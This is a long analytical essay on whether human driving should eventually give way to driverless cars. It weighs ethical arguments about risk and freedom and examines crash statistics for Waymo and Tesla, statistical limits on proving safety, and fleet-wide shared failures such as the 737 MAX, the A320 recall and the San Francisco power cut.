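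The objections to the evidence are stronger. The letter relied on a study of Waymo's data by Waymo's own employees. Zipper's January 2026 reply to the essay quoted independent researchers who were not convinced that the cars were safer than human drivers. IIHS has since independently found fewer crashes, which weakens that objection but does not settle whether the cars prevent deaths.

Slotkin also expects a different pattern of benefits from the one the vaccination argument assumes. In the NHPR interview *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'*, Slotkin said that early adoption might bring disproportionate benefits, and gave a hypothetical example in which 30% adoption cuts deaths by 40%. If so, the first driverless cars would bring much of the benefit, and forcing the last human drivers to switch would save fewer lives than Bhargava and Berkey suppose.

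### Speed limiters and Sunday drives

If people must never impose needless risks on others, they may have to give up much more than driving. For example, speed limiters would also save many lives, but most countries have not made drivers accept them. Sparrow and Howard answer that the public sees a limiter as a restriction on the driver but will see a driverless car as an improvement, and so will have less sympathy for people who refuse one. This may predict public opinion well, but it doesn't explain why refusing a limiter is acceptable.

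In *Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives*, Turner (2025) better explains why people may reject lower speed limits. Turner defends a general duty to replace a harmful practice when a less harmful one is affordable, accessible and does the same job. For example, surgery without anaesthetic plausibly became wrong only when ether and chloroform became available in the 1840s. Much lower speed limits would make everyone's journeys longer, so slow driving does not do the same job as fast driving. But a limiter set to the existing legal limit prevents only speeds that drivers have no right to use. To be consistent, anyone who defends a duty to stop driving should therefore say that people already ought to accept such limiters.

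Someone who drives to work by hand instead of riding in a safer driverless car adds only the difference between the two risks to other people, while someone who takes an equally long Sunday drive instead of watching television adds the whole risk of driving. So if driving to work by hand would be wrong because of the risk it adds, the Sunday drive is already wrong today. Most people see nothing wrong with it, which suggests that a risk has to pass some threshold before it wrongs anyone. At the American death rate of early 2026, a ten-mile drive has about a one in ten million chance of killing someone, including the driver. A car 10% safer would lower that chance by about one in a hundred million.

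Bhargava and Berkey accept the awkward implication that driving on public roads merely for pleasure is often wrong even now. In *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, Müller and Gogoll (2020) reject the threshold. They use a thought experiment about hand grenades to argue that the risk in traffic is not negligible, and that people accept such risks only in return for compensation. The obvious compensation in traffic is being able to travel by car oneself, and people would keep that if everyone switched to driverless cars.

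Turner keeps a threshold but applies it to the total harm a practice does. Human driving easily exceeds it, even if no single trip would. This seems the right measure for a law, because a ban applies to every trip. It is less clear that one careful driver wrongs a pedestrian by adding a risk of one in a hundred million.

### The freedom to drive

Libertarian defenders of manual driving start from John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrict people only to prevent harm to others. On one reading, "harm" means violating someone's rights, so if careful drivers violate nobody's rights, the state may not ban them from driving, even to save lives overall. The legal scholar Michael Dorf, who supports an eventual ban, argued in Verdict (2016) that claims to freedom are strongest when people risk only themselves, whereas drivers also endanger others. He pointed out that hand signals can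 replace indicator lights, yet nobody now thinks people should be free to sell or drive a car without the lights.

Requiring indicator lights barely burdens drivers, whereas a ban on human driving would end an activity that many people love. The Human Driving Association, which had 10,000 members according to UnHerd (2019), has called for a constitutional right to drive. Udo di Fabio, a former German constitutional judge who chaired the country's ethics commission on automated driving, said that people should be able to decide whether to give up control of the car, according to CleanTechnica's *The German Constitution May Protect A Right To Human Driving* (2020). The philosopher and mechanic Matthew Crawford defends driving in his book *Why We Drive*, which Mind Matters News (2020) discusses.

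Bhargava and Berkey reply that giving up the pleasure of driving is a modest loss, and that this pleasure no more excuses the risk to others than the pleasure of drinking excuses drunk driving. They would let enthusiasts drive on private roads and race tracks. *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?* reaches a similar compromise, a right to drive only off public roads. Müller and Gogoll also end by proposing a way to reconcile people's fondness for driving with a ban on human driving in regular traffic. The Drive's *We Need An NRA-Type Lobby for Human Driving* would let people keep driving on public roads, but with harder tests, advanced licences that allow higher speeds, and limited-performance cars for beginners.

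A more serious worry about freedom is who would control the cars. The journalist Charles Cooke, whose argument for a right to drive has been disputed by R Street, fears constant surveillance. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a hypothetical car programmed to prevent harm to humans, and raises the question of whether it would let its owner go to a party. If a company or a government could refuse people's journeys, a driverless car would no longer serve their purposes as well as an ordinary one, and the third of Bhargava and Berkey's conditions would fail. A duty to give up driving therefore depends on legal limits to that power as well as on safe cars.

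### Drivers who are safer than average

A small share of drivers, mostly young or reckless, cause most road deaths. Sparrow and Howard acknowledge that a driverless car could therefore be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers. They say a utilitarian would introduce the cars as soon as they were safer than the average driver. A Kantian, who objects to trading one person's safety for another's, might wait until they were safer than most drivers or even the best one.

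Even a utilitarian may have reason not to make everyone switch to self-driving cars. Suppose that everyone drives the same distance and that 10% of drivers cause half of all deaths. The other 90% then have a death rate 44% below the average. If everyone had to use a car that was 30% safer than average, deaths would fall by 30%. If only the dangerous 10% had to use it, deaths would fall by 43%, because the other drivers are already safer than the car. If the car were 80% safer than average, switching everyone would cut deaths by 80%, compared with 48% for switching only the dangerous drivers.

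Sparrow and Howard expected engineers to quickly close the gap between the average driver and the best one. If Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes also applied to deaths, its cars would already be well past the point where switching everyone saves more lives in this example. Until cars reach that point, the case for starting with dangerous drivers is strong. University of Sydney's *But what if I like driving* (2018) proposes using technology to control the vehicles of people who endanger others while respecting drivers who cause no accidents. North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?* similarly finds the case for a duty strongest where drinking or a medical condition greatly raises a driver's risk.

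Whether a person has a duty to give up control depends on their own risk, which few people know. Most drivers think they are better than average, so many would wrongly claim an exemption, much as experts claim too many broken-leg exceptions. Slotkin told NHPR that people who think they can drive after two drinks feel in control, yet fear a robot that is statistically better than they are. A careful driver may have no duty to switch, but an insurer's records would be better evidence of that than the driver's opinion.

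### Surgeons and pilots

Bhargava and Berkey's first premise covers any goal, so it should apply beyond driving. If a machine could perform an operation more safely at the same cost, a surgeon who insisted on doing it by hand would put the patient at needless risk. But a hospital can tell the patient the odds and let them choose, which a driver can't do for every pedestrian. The surgeon's first duty would therefore be to offer the machine. A ban on human surgeons would be harder to justify than a ban on human drivers, because the risk of surgery falls mainly on someone who has agreed to it. A patient might also reasonably prefer a surgeon whose record on that operation was better than the machine's.

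Pilots are more like drivers, since passengers don't choose who flies the plane and people on the ground have no say. But airline pilots already work with extensive automation, so the alternative to a machine flying alone is a crew and a machine flying together. Even if an autopilot had fewer accidents than a pilot flying by hand, it would not follow that the pilot should leave the cockpit. Under the first premise, the airline would have to use whichever arrangement was safest for others at a comparable cost, and that might still include a pilot.

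## What the record of driverless cars shows, and what no record can show

The argument for a duty to stop driving, like RAND's argument for early release, applies only once machines are safer than people, so we need a way to tell when they are. Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles to show fairly clearly whether they are safer when it comes to ordinary crashes on city streets. Deaths are much rarer, so the same miles reveal far less about them. Some failures are so rare that no practical amount of driving could show how often they happen.

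### How to build a human benchmark

To build a human benchmark, analysts divide the number of crashes by the miles people drove. In the US, the crash counts usually come from police reports and the mileage from government traffic estimates. Analysts then compare this rate with the same rate for a driverless fleet. The result can change a great deal depending on which crashes and miles they include.

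Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a fleet that stays off freeways needs a human benchmark that excludes them too. Crash rates also vary within a city. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most and adds an estimate of unreported crashes, which gives human drivers in San Francisco 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. By Waymo's count, its own cars there had 0.67, which is 90% lower. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), averaged police-reported crashes over the whole urban area, including Oakland, and got a benchmark of 1.27. Waymo's rate is only 47% below that. This second comparison isn't fair, because the two sources define an injury crash differently, but it shows how much the percentage depends on the benchmark.

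NHTSA also estimates that drivers do not report to police about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone, whereas driverless-car companies have had to report even minor crashes. Waymo corrects its injury benchmark for this underreporting. Without the correction, its 82% reduction would be about 74%.

A less obvious mistake is to compare a fleet's crashed cars with a country's crashes. According to Waymo, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A driverless fleet's crash rate is the number of its own cars that crash per million miles, so it should be compared with 3.3. A fleet with an average crash rate would look over 70% more dangerous than it is if it were compared with 1.9.

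Analysts can't correct for everything. Waymo's main cities get almost no snow, so its record can't be used to judge how it drives on winter roads. Driving late at night is more dangerous than driving by day, but the government's mileage figures are annual averages, so analysts can't compare Waymo's taxis with people driving at the same hours. The comparison may therefore be unfair to Waymo, since 41% of its crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

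Newer cars have better safety equipment, so part of a driverless car's advantage could come from the car and not the software. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re tested this with insurance claims from 25 million miles of driving. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so vehicle age made little difference to the comparison.

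Drunk drivers raise the average death rate for human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), an earlier RAND report, states that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes. If none of those crashes would have happened without the alcohol, and drunk people drive only a small share of all miles, then sober drivers would have a death rate about 41% below the average. The true gap is probably smaller, because alcohol can be present in a crash without causing it. Calculating it properly would require knowing how many miles drunk people drive.

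The right benchmark depends on whom the machine replaces. To predict deaths if machines did all the driving, analysts should include drunk drivers in the benchmark, because machines would replace them too. For a taxi fleet, the closest comparison is with people who drive for a living. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the crash rates of driverless cars in San Francisco with those of human ride-hail drivers. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the human drivers and Cruise's crashed much more often, though each company had reported at most about a million driverless miles.

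### Human error and the 90% figure

Kalra and Paddock, like many writers on driverless cars, repeat that human error causes more than 90% of crashes. The figure comes from an NHTSA survey of crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators gave each crash a "critical reason", the last failure in the chain of events leading to it, and assigned 94% of these reasons to drivers. NHTSA warned that the critical reason was not the same as the cause. For example, investigators could assign the critical reason to a driver who misjudged a confusing junction, even though a roundabout would have prevented the crash.

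When people do all the driving, nearly every crash will involve a human mistake, whether the drivers are good or bad. The survey counted drivers' failures but not the far more common occasions when they avoided a crash. Many people infer that machines would prevent about 94% of crashes, but a machine that eliminates human mistakes can still crash more often if it makes more mistakes of its own.

In 2020, IIHS researchers went back to the survey's crashes and estimated that driverless cars would avoid about a third of them if they saw better than people and could not be drunk or fall asleep, but otherwise drove as people do. Many of the rest involved choices, such as driving too fast for the conditions, that a driverless car would avoid only if its designers put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

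A driverless car also shares the road with people who make mistakes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. In 24 more, someone hit a stopped Waymo from another direction or ran into a moving one. Investigators using the NHTSA survey's method would probably assign most of these crashes to human drivers, but having a machine drive the Waymo did not prevent them.

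Waymo's cars made mistakes too, mostly by stopping where they shouldn't. In October 2025, a routing error sent one onto a freeway it was not equipped to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, and the car stopped on his foot and stayed there for more than eight minutes. The review relied on Waymo's own descriptions, which may be biased in its cars' favor. Comparisons of crash rates avoid this problem by counting every crash regardless of blame.

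### The insurance institute's study

Teoh and colleagues began with the reports that companies must file under a 2021 federal order. They removed duplicates, which reduced 1,692 reports to 977 incidents. They then excluded cases where a person was driving, the car was off the public road, or the event did not amount to a crash, which left 736.

Many of these were trivial, because until June 2025 the order covered almost any physical contact. The researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the crashes on which no two did. They judged that 159 crashes were or might be reportable, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so they could not calculate a rate for any other company.

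The 64 crashes happened over 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Human drivers covered 222 billion non-freeway miles in the same urban areas. The last column below gives Waymo's own, later figures for injury crashes.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference | Waymo's figure for injury crashes, to June 2026 |
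|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −71% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −65% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | −84% |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | −82% |

Austin is the only city where Waymo did worse than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts its crash rate there 4% higher, but that figure rests on two crashes. With one crash fewer, the rate would have been 48% below the human rate. Two crashes in so few miles are consistent with anything from a rate nearly 90% lower than the human rate to one almost four times as high, so the 4% difference matters little.

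The overall result is much firmer, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75% for the reduction. But the result depends on the researchers' judgment of which crashes people would have reported. If they had counted all 372 of Waymo's driverless incidents in their final sample, its rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, over 80% higher than the human rate, whereas counting only the 25 they felt sure about would have put it 88% below the human rate. Waymo would only match human drivers if the researchers had wrongly dismissed about 139 of 308 minor incidents. That seems unlikely, since most were very gentle collisions and the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

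Waymo's cars were in 81% fewer injury crashes, a figure based on 14 crashes. Part of this reduction comes from having fewer people to hurt, since nobody was in the Waymo in 31 of the 64 reportable crashes. Waymo says that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its cars have had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle. So empty seats can't explain most of the reduction in injury crashes.

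The types of crash fit the idea that the software drives more carefully than people do. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance. The study had three crashes involving cyclists, too few to show whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's researchers reached similar conclusions in a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025. The study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), divided crashes into 11 types. Crashes between vehicles at intersections fell most, with those involving a reported injury 96% rarer than for human drivers (confidence interval 87% to 99%). No type was significantly more common for Waymo's cars.

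Both studies use Waymo's mileage figures without independent verification. If the company overstated its miles, all its calculated crash rates would be too low. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) offers a partial check because it compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. If intersection crashes have fallen more than crashes in general, they should make up a smaller share of those that remain. Its results agree with Waymo's on intersection crashes and single-vehicle crashes. But a fleet that had twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix, so this method cannot confirm the overall reduction.

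By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than expected from the company's human benchmark, a difference of 841 crashes. They had nine injury crashes involving cyclists, 86% fewer than the expected 65, which largely settles the question IIHS had left open. They had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the expected 58.

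Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. People have died in at least two crashes involving its driverless cars. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, in what NBC Bay Area described as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Waymo's account, in which the impact threw the rider into the next lane. Another car hit the motorcyclist, who died in hospital, according to Understanding AI.

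### Tesla's disputed figures

Waymo's results don't carry over to other companies. Tesla sells a driver-assistance feature called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and runs a small taxi service that began in Austin in 2025. Critics dispute its safety figures for both.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard supporting its requests for regulatory exemptions, covers nearly 2 billion miles driven with its supervised driving feature in 2025. It reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than in Teslas driven manually. Comparing Teslas with other Teslas accounts for vehicle age better than comparing them with the national average would. But drivers choose when to turn the feature on, and they may do so on easier trips. They also watch the road and can take over, so the figures reflect the combined performance of driver and software and cannot show how safely the software would drive alone.

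Tesla's comparison with the average American driver is weaker. In a June 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), US senators objected that Tesla counted its own crashes only when an airbag went off, but counted other drivers' crashes when a vehicle needed towing. Many crashes require a tow but don't set off an airbag, so this makes Tesla look safer than it is. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, also argued that the human crash rate Tesla uses is too high for comparable vehicles. Stan (2026), in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*, reported that Tesla had given Swedish and Dutch regulators figures that researchers considered misleading. Tesla admits that its US average has limitations but calls the safety improvement "clear and undeniable".

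Critics of Tesla's taxi service have sometimes chosen convenient benchmarks too. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, most of them driven with a safety monitor aboard. It reported that this rate was four times the human rate using Tesla's figure for minor collisions, and eight times using a federal estimate of one crash every 500,000 miles. The larger multiple probably comes from comparing minor bumps with more serious crashes, the same mismatch that makes Waymo look worse than human drivers when analysts count every contact.

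Comparing Tesla with Waymo avoids part of that problem, because both report to the same federal database. Tesla's 14 crashes come to about 17 per million miles, compared with 7.4 for all of Waymo's driverless incidents in the IIHS sample. The reporting rules covered more minor incidents for Waymo, so a like-for-like comparison might be even less favourable to Tesla.

In July 2026 Tesla said its cars had driven 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The federal crash reports are more informative, because Tesla does not decide what counts as notable in them. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts 24 driverless crashes in those reports, starting with about three a month from May to July.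 Tesla had driven nearly 2 million driverless miles by the end of September, so its rate was about 12 crashes per million miles. That is lower than Fortune's figure but higher than Waymo's. Both Tesla counts are small, and the two companies drove in different places.

### The rule of three

Even if nobody had been hurt in Tesla's 380,000 miles, they would have been weak evidence of safety, because a dangerous car can go a long way without injuring anyone. If a system has run for n miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. For Tesla's cars, that would be 7.9 injury crashes per million miles, more than twice Waymo's benchmark of 3.25 for human drivers in Austin.

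The rule follows from the chance of a lucky streak. If a car has a probability p of killing someone in any given mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so a car with a rate above 3/n would drive n miles without a death less than one time in 20.

Kalra and Paddock applied this to the 2013 US traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as the average driver. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

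RAND's report "Driving to Safety" concluded that no company could prove its cars were safe enough by test-driving them before release. RAND's later model assumed the cars were already safer than people when they went on sale, but a regulator could not have known this from the number of deaths in testing. Waymo reached 271 million miles only by putting thousands of cars into service.

### After the first deaths

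Each death increases the distance a fleet must drive to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles. The table gives this distance in miles for different numbers of deaths. The last column shows how many deaths average drivers would cause over the same distance.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed | Deaths expected with average drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 3.0 |
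| 1 | 435 million | 4.7 |
| 2 | 578 million | 6.3 |
| 3 | 711 million | 7.8 |
| 5 | 964 million | 10.5 |
| 10 | 1,556 million | 17.0 |

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had two deaths on record, a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles. The 95% upper bound on that rate was 2.3, more than twice the national average. Average drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, with a 43% chance of causing two or fewer by luck alone. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is below the national average, Waymo would need a total of 578 million miles without a third death, more than twice what the cars had driven. At 50 million miles a quarter, that would take about another year and a half, or less if the fleet grows as planned.

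The national death rate is a poor benchmark for Waymo, however, because it counts a fatal crash between two cars once. Waymo's total includes any fatal crash that one of its cars is in, so a fair comparison would count both cars. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers on city roads other than freeways were in fatal crashes 4,895 times, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, with only a 6% chance of two or fewer.

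By this benchmark, Waymo was already close to showing that its cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. It would pass the 95% test at about 286 million miles if its cars had no further fatal crashes before then. But the benchmark may still be too high, because it includes fast suburban roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and people are less likely to die in slower collisions.

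Showing how much safer a car is takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock considered a car with a death rate 20% below the human one. Its makers would need about 11 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it was safer. If the car were only 5% safer, showing that it was safer would take 215 billion miles. Estimating a death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate requires observing about 96 deaths.

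Larger safety improvements take fewer miles to demonstrate. By the same formula, a car that halved the death rate would need about 1.1 billion miles. A car that just meets RAND's Improve10 standard is therefore the hardest kind to verify, even though the case for early release depends on regulators recognising it. The human death rate also changes over time, and was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. The car's software changes too, so miles driven before an update may not count as evidence afterwards.

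### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers faced a harder version of this problem decades ago. Regulators expect a flight system on a passenger aircraft to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. The human benchmark for driving, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, is about one death in 3 million hours at 30 miles per hour, which is over 300 times less demanding.

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Under the rule of three, it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single computer. A thousand computers running together would still need about 340 years. Engineers can't solve this by fixing each fault they find and projecting the improvement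 forward, because the last few faults appear too rarely to check the projection.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what to expect from a system that has run without failing when there is no other evidence about it. One way to represent this ignorance is to treat every possible failure rate as equally likely at the start. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is then t / (t + s), so a failure-free period gives only about an even chance of another as long.

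The chance of one half comes from one standard way of representing ignorance, and another gives 71%. On either assumption, the chance falls quickly over longer periods. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only a 10% chance of running for the next 9,000 without failing.

Waymo's cars, for example, had driven 50 million miles by the end of 2024 without being in a fatal crash. Under the formula, they had an even chance of driving another 50 million without one, but the first came within the next seven million. A fast-growing fleet faces this problem constantly, because each year it drives much further than in all previous years combined.

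This matters most for rare disasters, such as a fault that strikes a whole fleet. If one type of failure happens on average once in 10 billion miles, the chance that it would have appeared in Waymo's first 271 million miles is under 3%. So a record can show that a machine prevents ordinary crashes without showing whether the rare failures in the fourth step of the long-run argument would outweigh that benefit.

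### Evidence from outside the record

People may start with some evidence about a system, such as how engineers built it, how earlier versions performed and what happened in simulation. Suppose a new car is either good, with 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 2, and it drives 100 million miles without killing anyone. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the car was good should now think there is an 86% chance. Someone who began at 95% should now be 99% sure, while a sceptic who began at 10% should still think the car is probably bad.

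Strong prior evidence can thus replace a great deal of driving. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify enough prior confidence to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, since the quality of a design process or a record with similar products supports only much weaker claims. Driving doesn't require a failure rate that low, so prior evidence can contribute more to showing that a driverless car is safe enough.

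Some evidence of safety can come from analysing the design. Before releasing new software, Waymo prepares a safety case, a structured argument that identifies hazards and gives evidence that the car can handle them. In one Waymo study, engineers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced a human driver with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is better evidence than the 94% figure, because it tests what a machine would do. But the study included only crashes that people had been in, so it could not include a driverless taxi stopping on a freeway after a routing error, a mistake no human driver had made.

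Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation, scenario tests, pilot programmes, and rules that regulators revise as they learn, but they expected some uncertainty to remain.

Analysts can also count events that are more common than deaths. Waymo's cars had three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, against an expected 58. That 95% reduction is too large to be luck, and the true reduction is very likely at least 85%. To treat this as evidence about deaths, one has to assume that a similar share of serious crashes is fatal whether a machine or a person is driving.

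Waymo's figures give some reason to doubt that assumption. They imply three serious crashes, two in San Francisco and one around Phoenix, which includes Tempe, so both known fatal crashes were probably among the three. For human drivers, the Waymo and IIHS benchmarks together suggest that about one serious crash in ten is fatal. Waymo's cars would then have had 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but only about two-thirds fewer fatal ones. One possible explanation is that the software avoids most crashes it could cause, leaving mainly those in which someone else hits the car at high speed. Three crashes are too few to distinguish that explanation from chance.

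## Failures shared by every copy of a system

The accidents in Waymo's crash record happened one at a time. A fleet can also fail all at once, because all its cars in effect have the same driver. A shared failure, which engineers call common-mode failure, happens when one flaw or event makes many copies of a system fail together.

Suppose 1,000 human drivers each make a serious mistake on one day in 1,000. About one driver makes such a mistake on a typical day, and the chance that all of them do on the same day is practically zero. Now suppose 1,000 cars run the same program, and something that happens on one day in 1,000 makes the program fail. The average is still one failure a day, but all 1,000 cars fail on the same day and none fail on the other 999 days.

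Human errors are partly correlated. Fog causes pile-ups, many drivers make the same mistake at a confusing junction, and more people drive drunk on New Year's Eve. But unlike copies of one program, people differ in eyesight, habits and caution, so the same fog rarely makes all of them crash.

Copies may have the same flaw from the start or acquire it in the same update. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals. An unusual event such as a power cut can also affect every copy in a city. An attacker who finds a way into one copy can get into the rest the same way. In 2015, after two researchers took control of a moving Jeep over the internet, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

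### Ten deaths a year against six

Suppose human error kills 10 people a year, in separate accidents, in a population that one fleet of machines could serve. The machines would kill one person a year in ordinary accidents, but each year they would also have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a shared failure that kills 5,000 people. That chance adds five expected deaths a year (5,000 ÷ 1,000), so the machines would cause an average of six deaths a year, compared with ten from human error. The chance of at least one such disaster over 30 years is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%.

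Over those 30 years, people would cause about 300 deaths on average and machines 180. The machines' average combines a 97% chance of about 30 deaths with a 3% chance of 5,000 or more. Deaths from human error would vary much less from year to year, exceeding 20 in only about one year in 600.

A regulator watching these machines would therefore probably see deaths fall by 90%, although the true long-run reduction is 40%. The regulator also wouldn't know that the chance of disaster was 1 in 1,000. The table shows what would happen if that chance were different.

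| Yearly chance of the shared failure | Average deaths a year from machines | Chance of 30 years without a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 99.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 97% |
| 1 in 500 | 11 | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | 51 | 74% |

The machines are safer than people only if the yearly chance of disaster is below about 1 in 556. At 1 in 100, they kill five times as many people on average as human error does, but they would probably still go 30 years without a disaster. By the rule of three, it would take nearly 1,700 years without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the machines were safer.

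A bigger fleet doesn't shorten that wait much. A thousand cars cover a thousand times as many miles as one, which helps measure ordinary crashes. But they all receive the same updates and go through the same storms, so they provide little more evidence about shared failures than a single car would. Operating in more cities exposes the software to more kinds of event, but also puts more people at risk if one of those events causes a failure.

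### The 737 MAX and the A320

The deadliest recent example of a shared flaw in transport was in MCAS, flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX that followed simple fixed rules and did not use AI. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and it relied on one sensor at a time. When that sensor was wrong, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

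Every 737 MAX had the flaw, but it took effect only when a sensor failed, so the aircraft failed at different times and there was time to act. The crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft just before its fatal flight had met the same fault and regained control by switching off the motor that moves the tail. After this first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration told pilots how to respond. It also estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators then grounded nearly 400 aircraft, and the US grounding lasted 20 months.

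Airbus repaired its A320 family much faster. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down, and at least 15 people went to hospital after it landed. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the flight-control computers, which again ran conventional software, not AI. On 28 November it recalled about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320-family fleet. Most only had to revert to an earlier software version, which took two or three hours, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the repair, and nobody had died.

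An update had apparently introduced the weakness, since returning to the older software fixed it. The update had reached thousands of aircraft before the weakness was exposed on one of them. Airlines were lucky that the first known failure happened at cruising altitude, where the crew had room to recover.

### Stalled taxis in San Francisco and Wuhan

Many of Waymo's AI-driven cars stopped in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, largely because there were too few staff to help them. A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and, in some cases, to ask remote staff for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for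 confirmation at once that staff fell behind, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited.

An operator that treats its cars' problems as independent can easily hire too few people for such a day. Suppose 500 cars each ask for help once in ten hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. Two people can answer 120 requests an hour, which is more than enough for the 50 that arrive. If a power cut makes every car ask once every 15 minutes, 2,000 requests arrive each hour.

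The stalled cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, Stanford University's internet law centre, pointed out that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is hard for an operator that manages each car separately. The known harm was congestion, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen taxis could obstruct the response to an earthquake, flood or fire.

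Waymo paused its service during the power cut. Three days later it announced a software update for the whole fleet, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The update would tell cars about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively, but it could help only in later power cuts.

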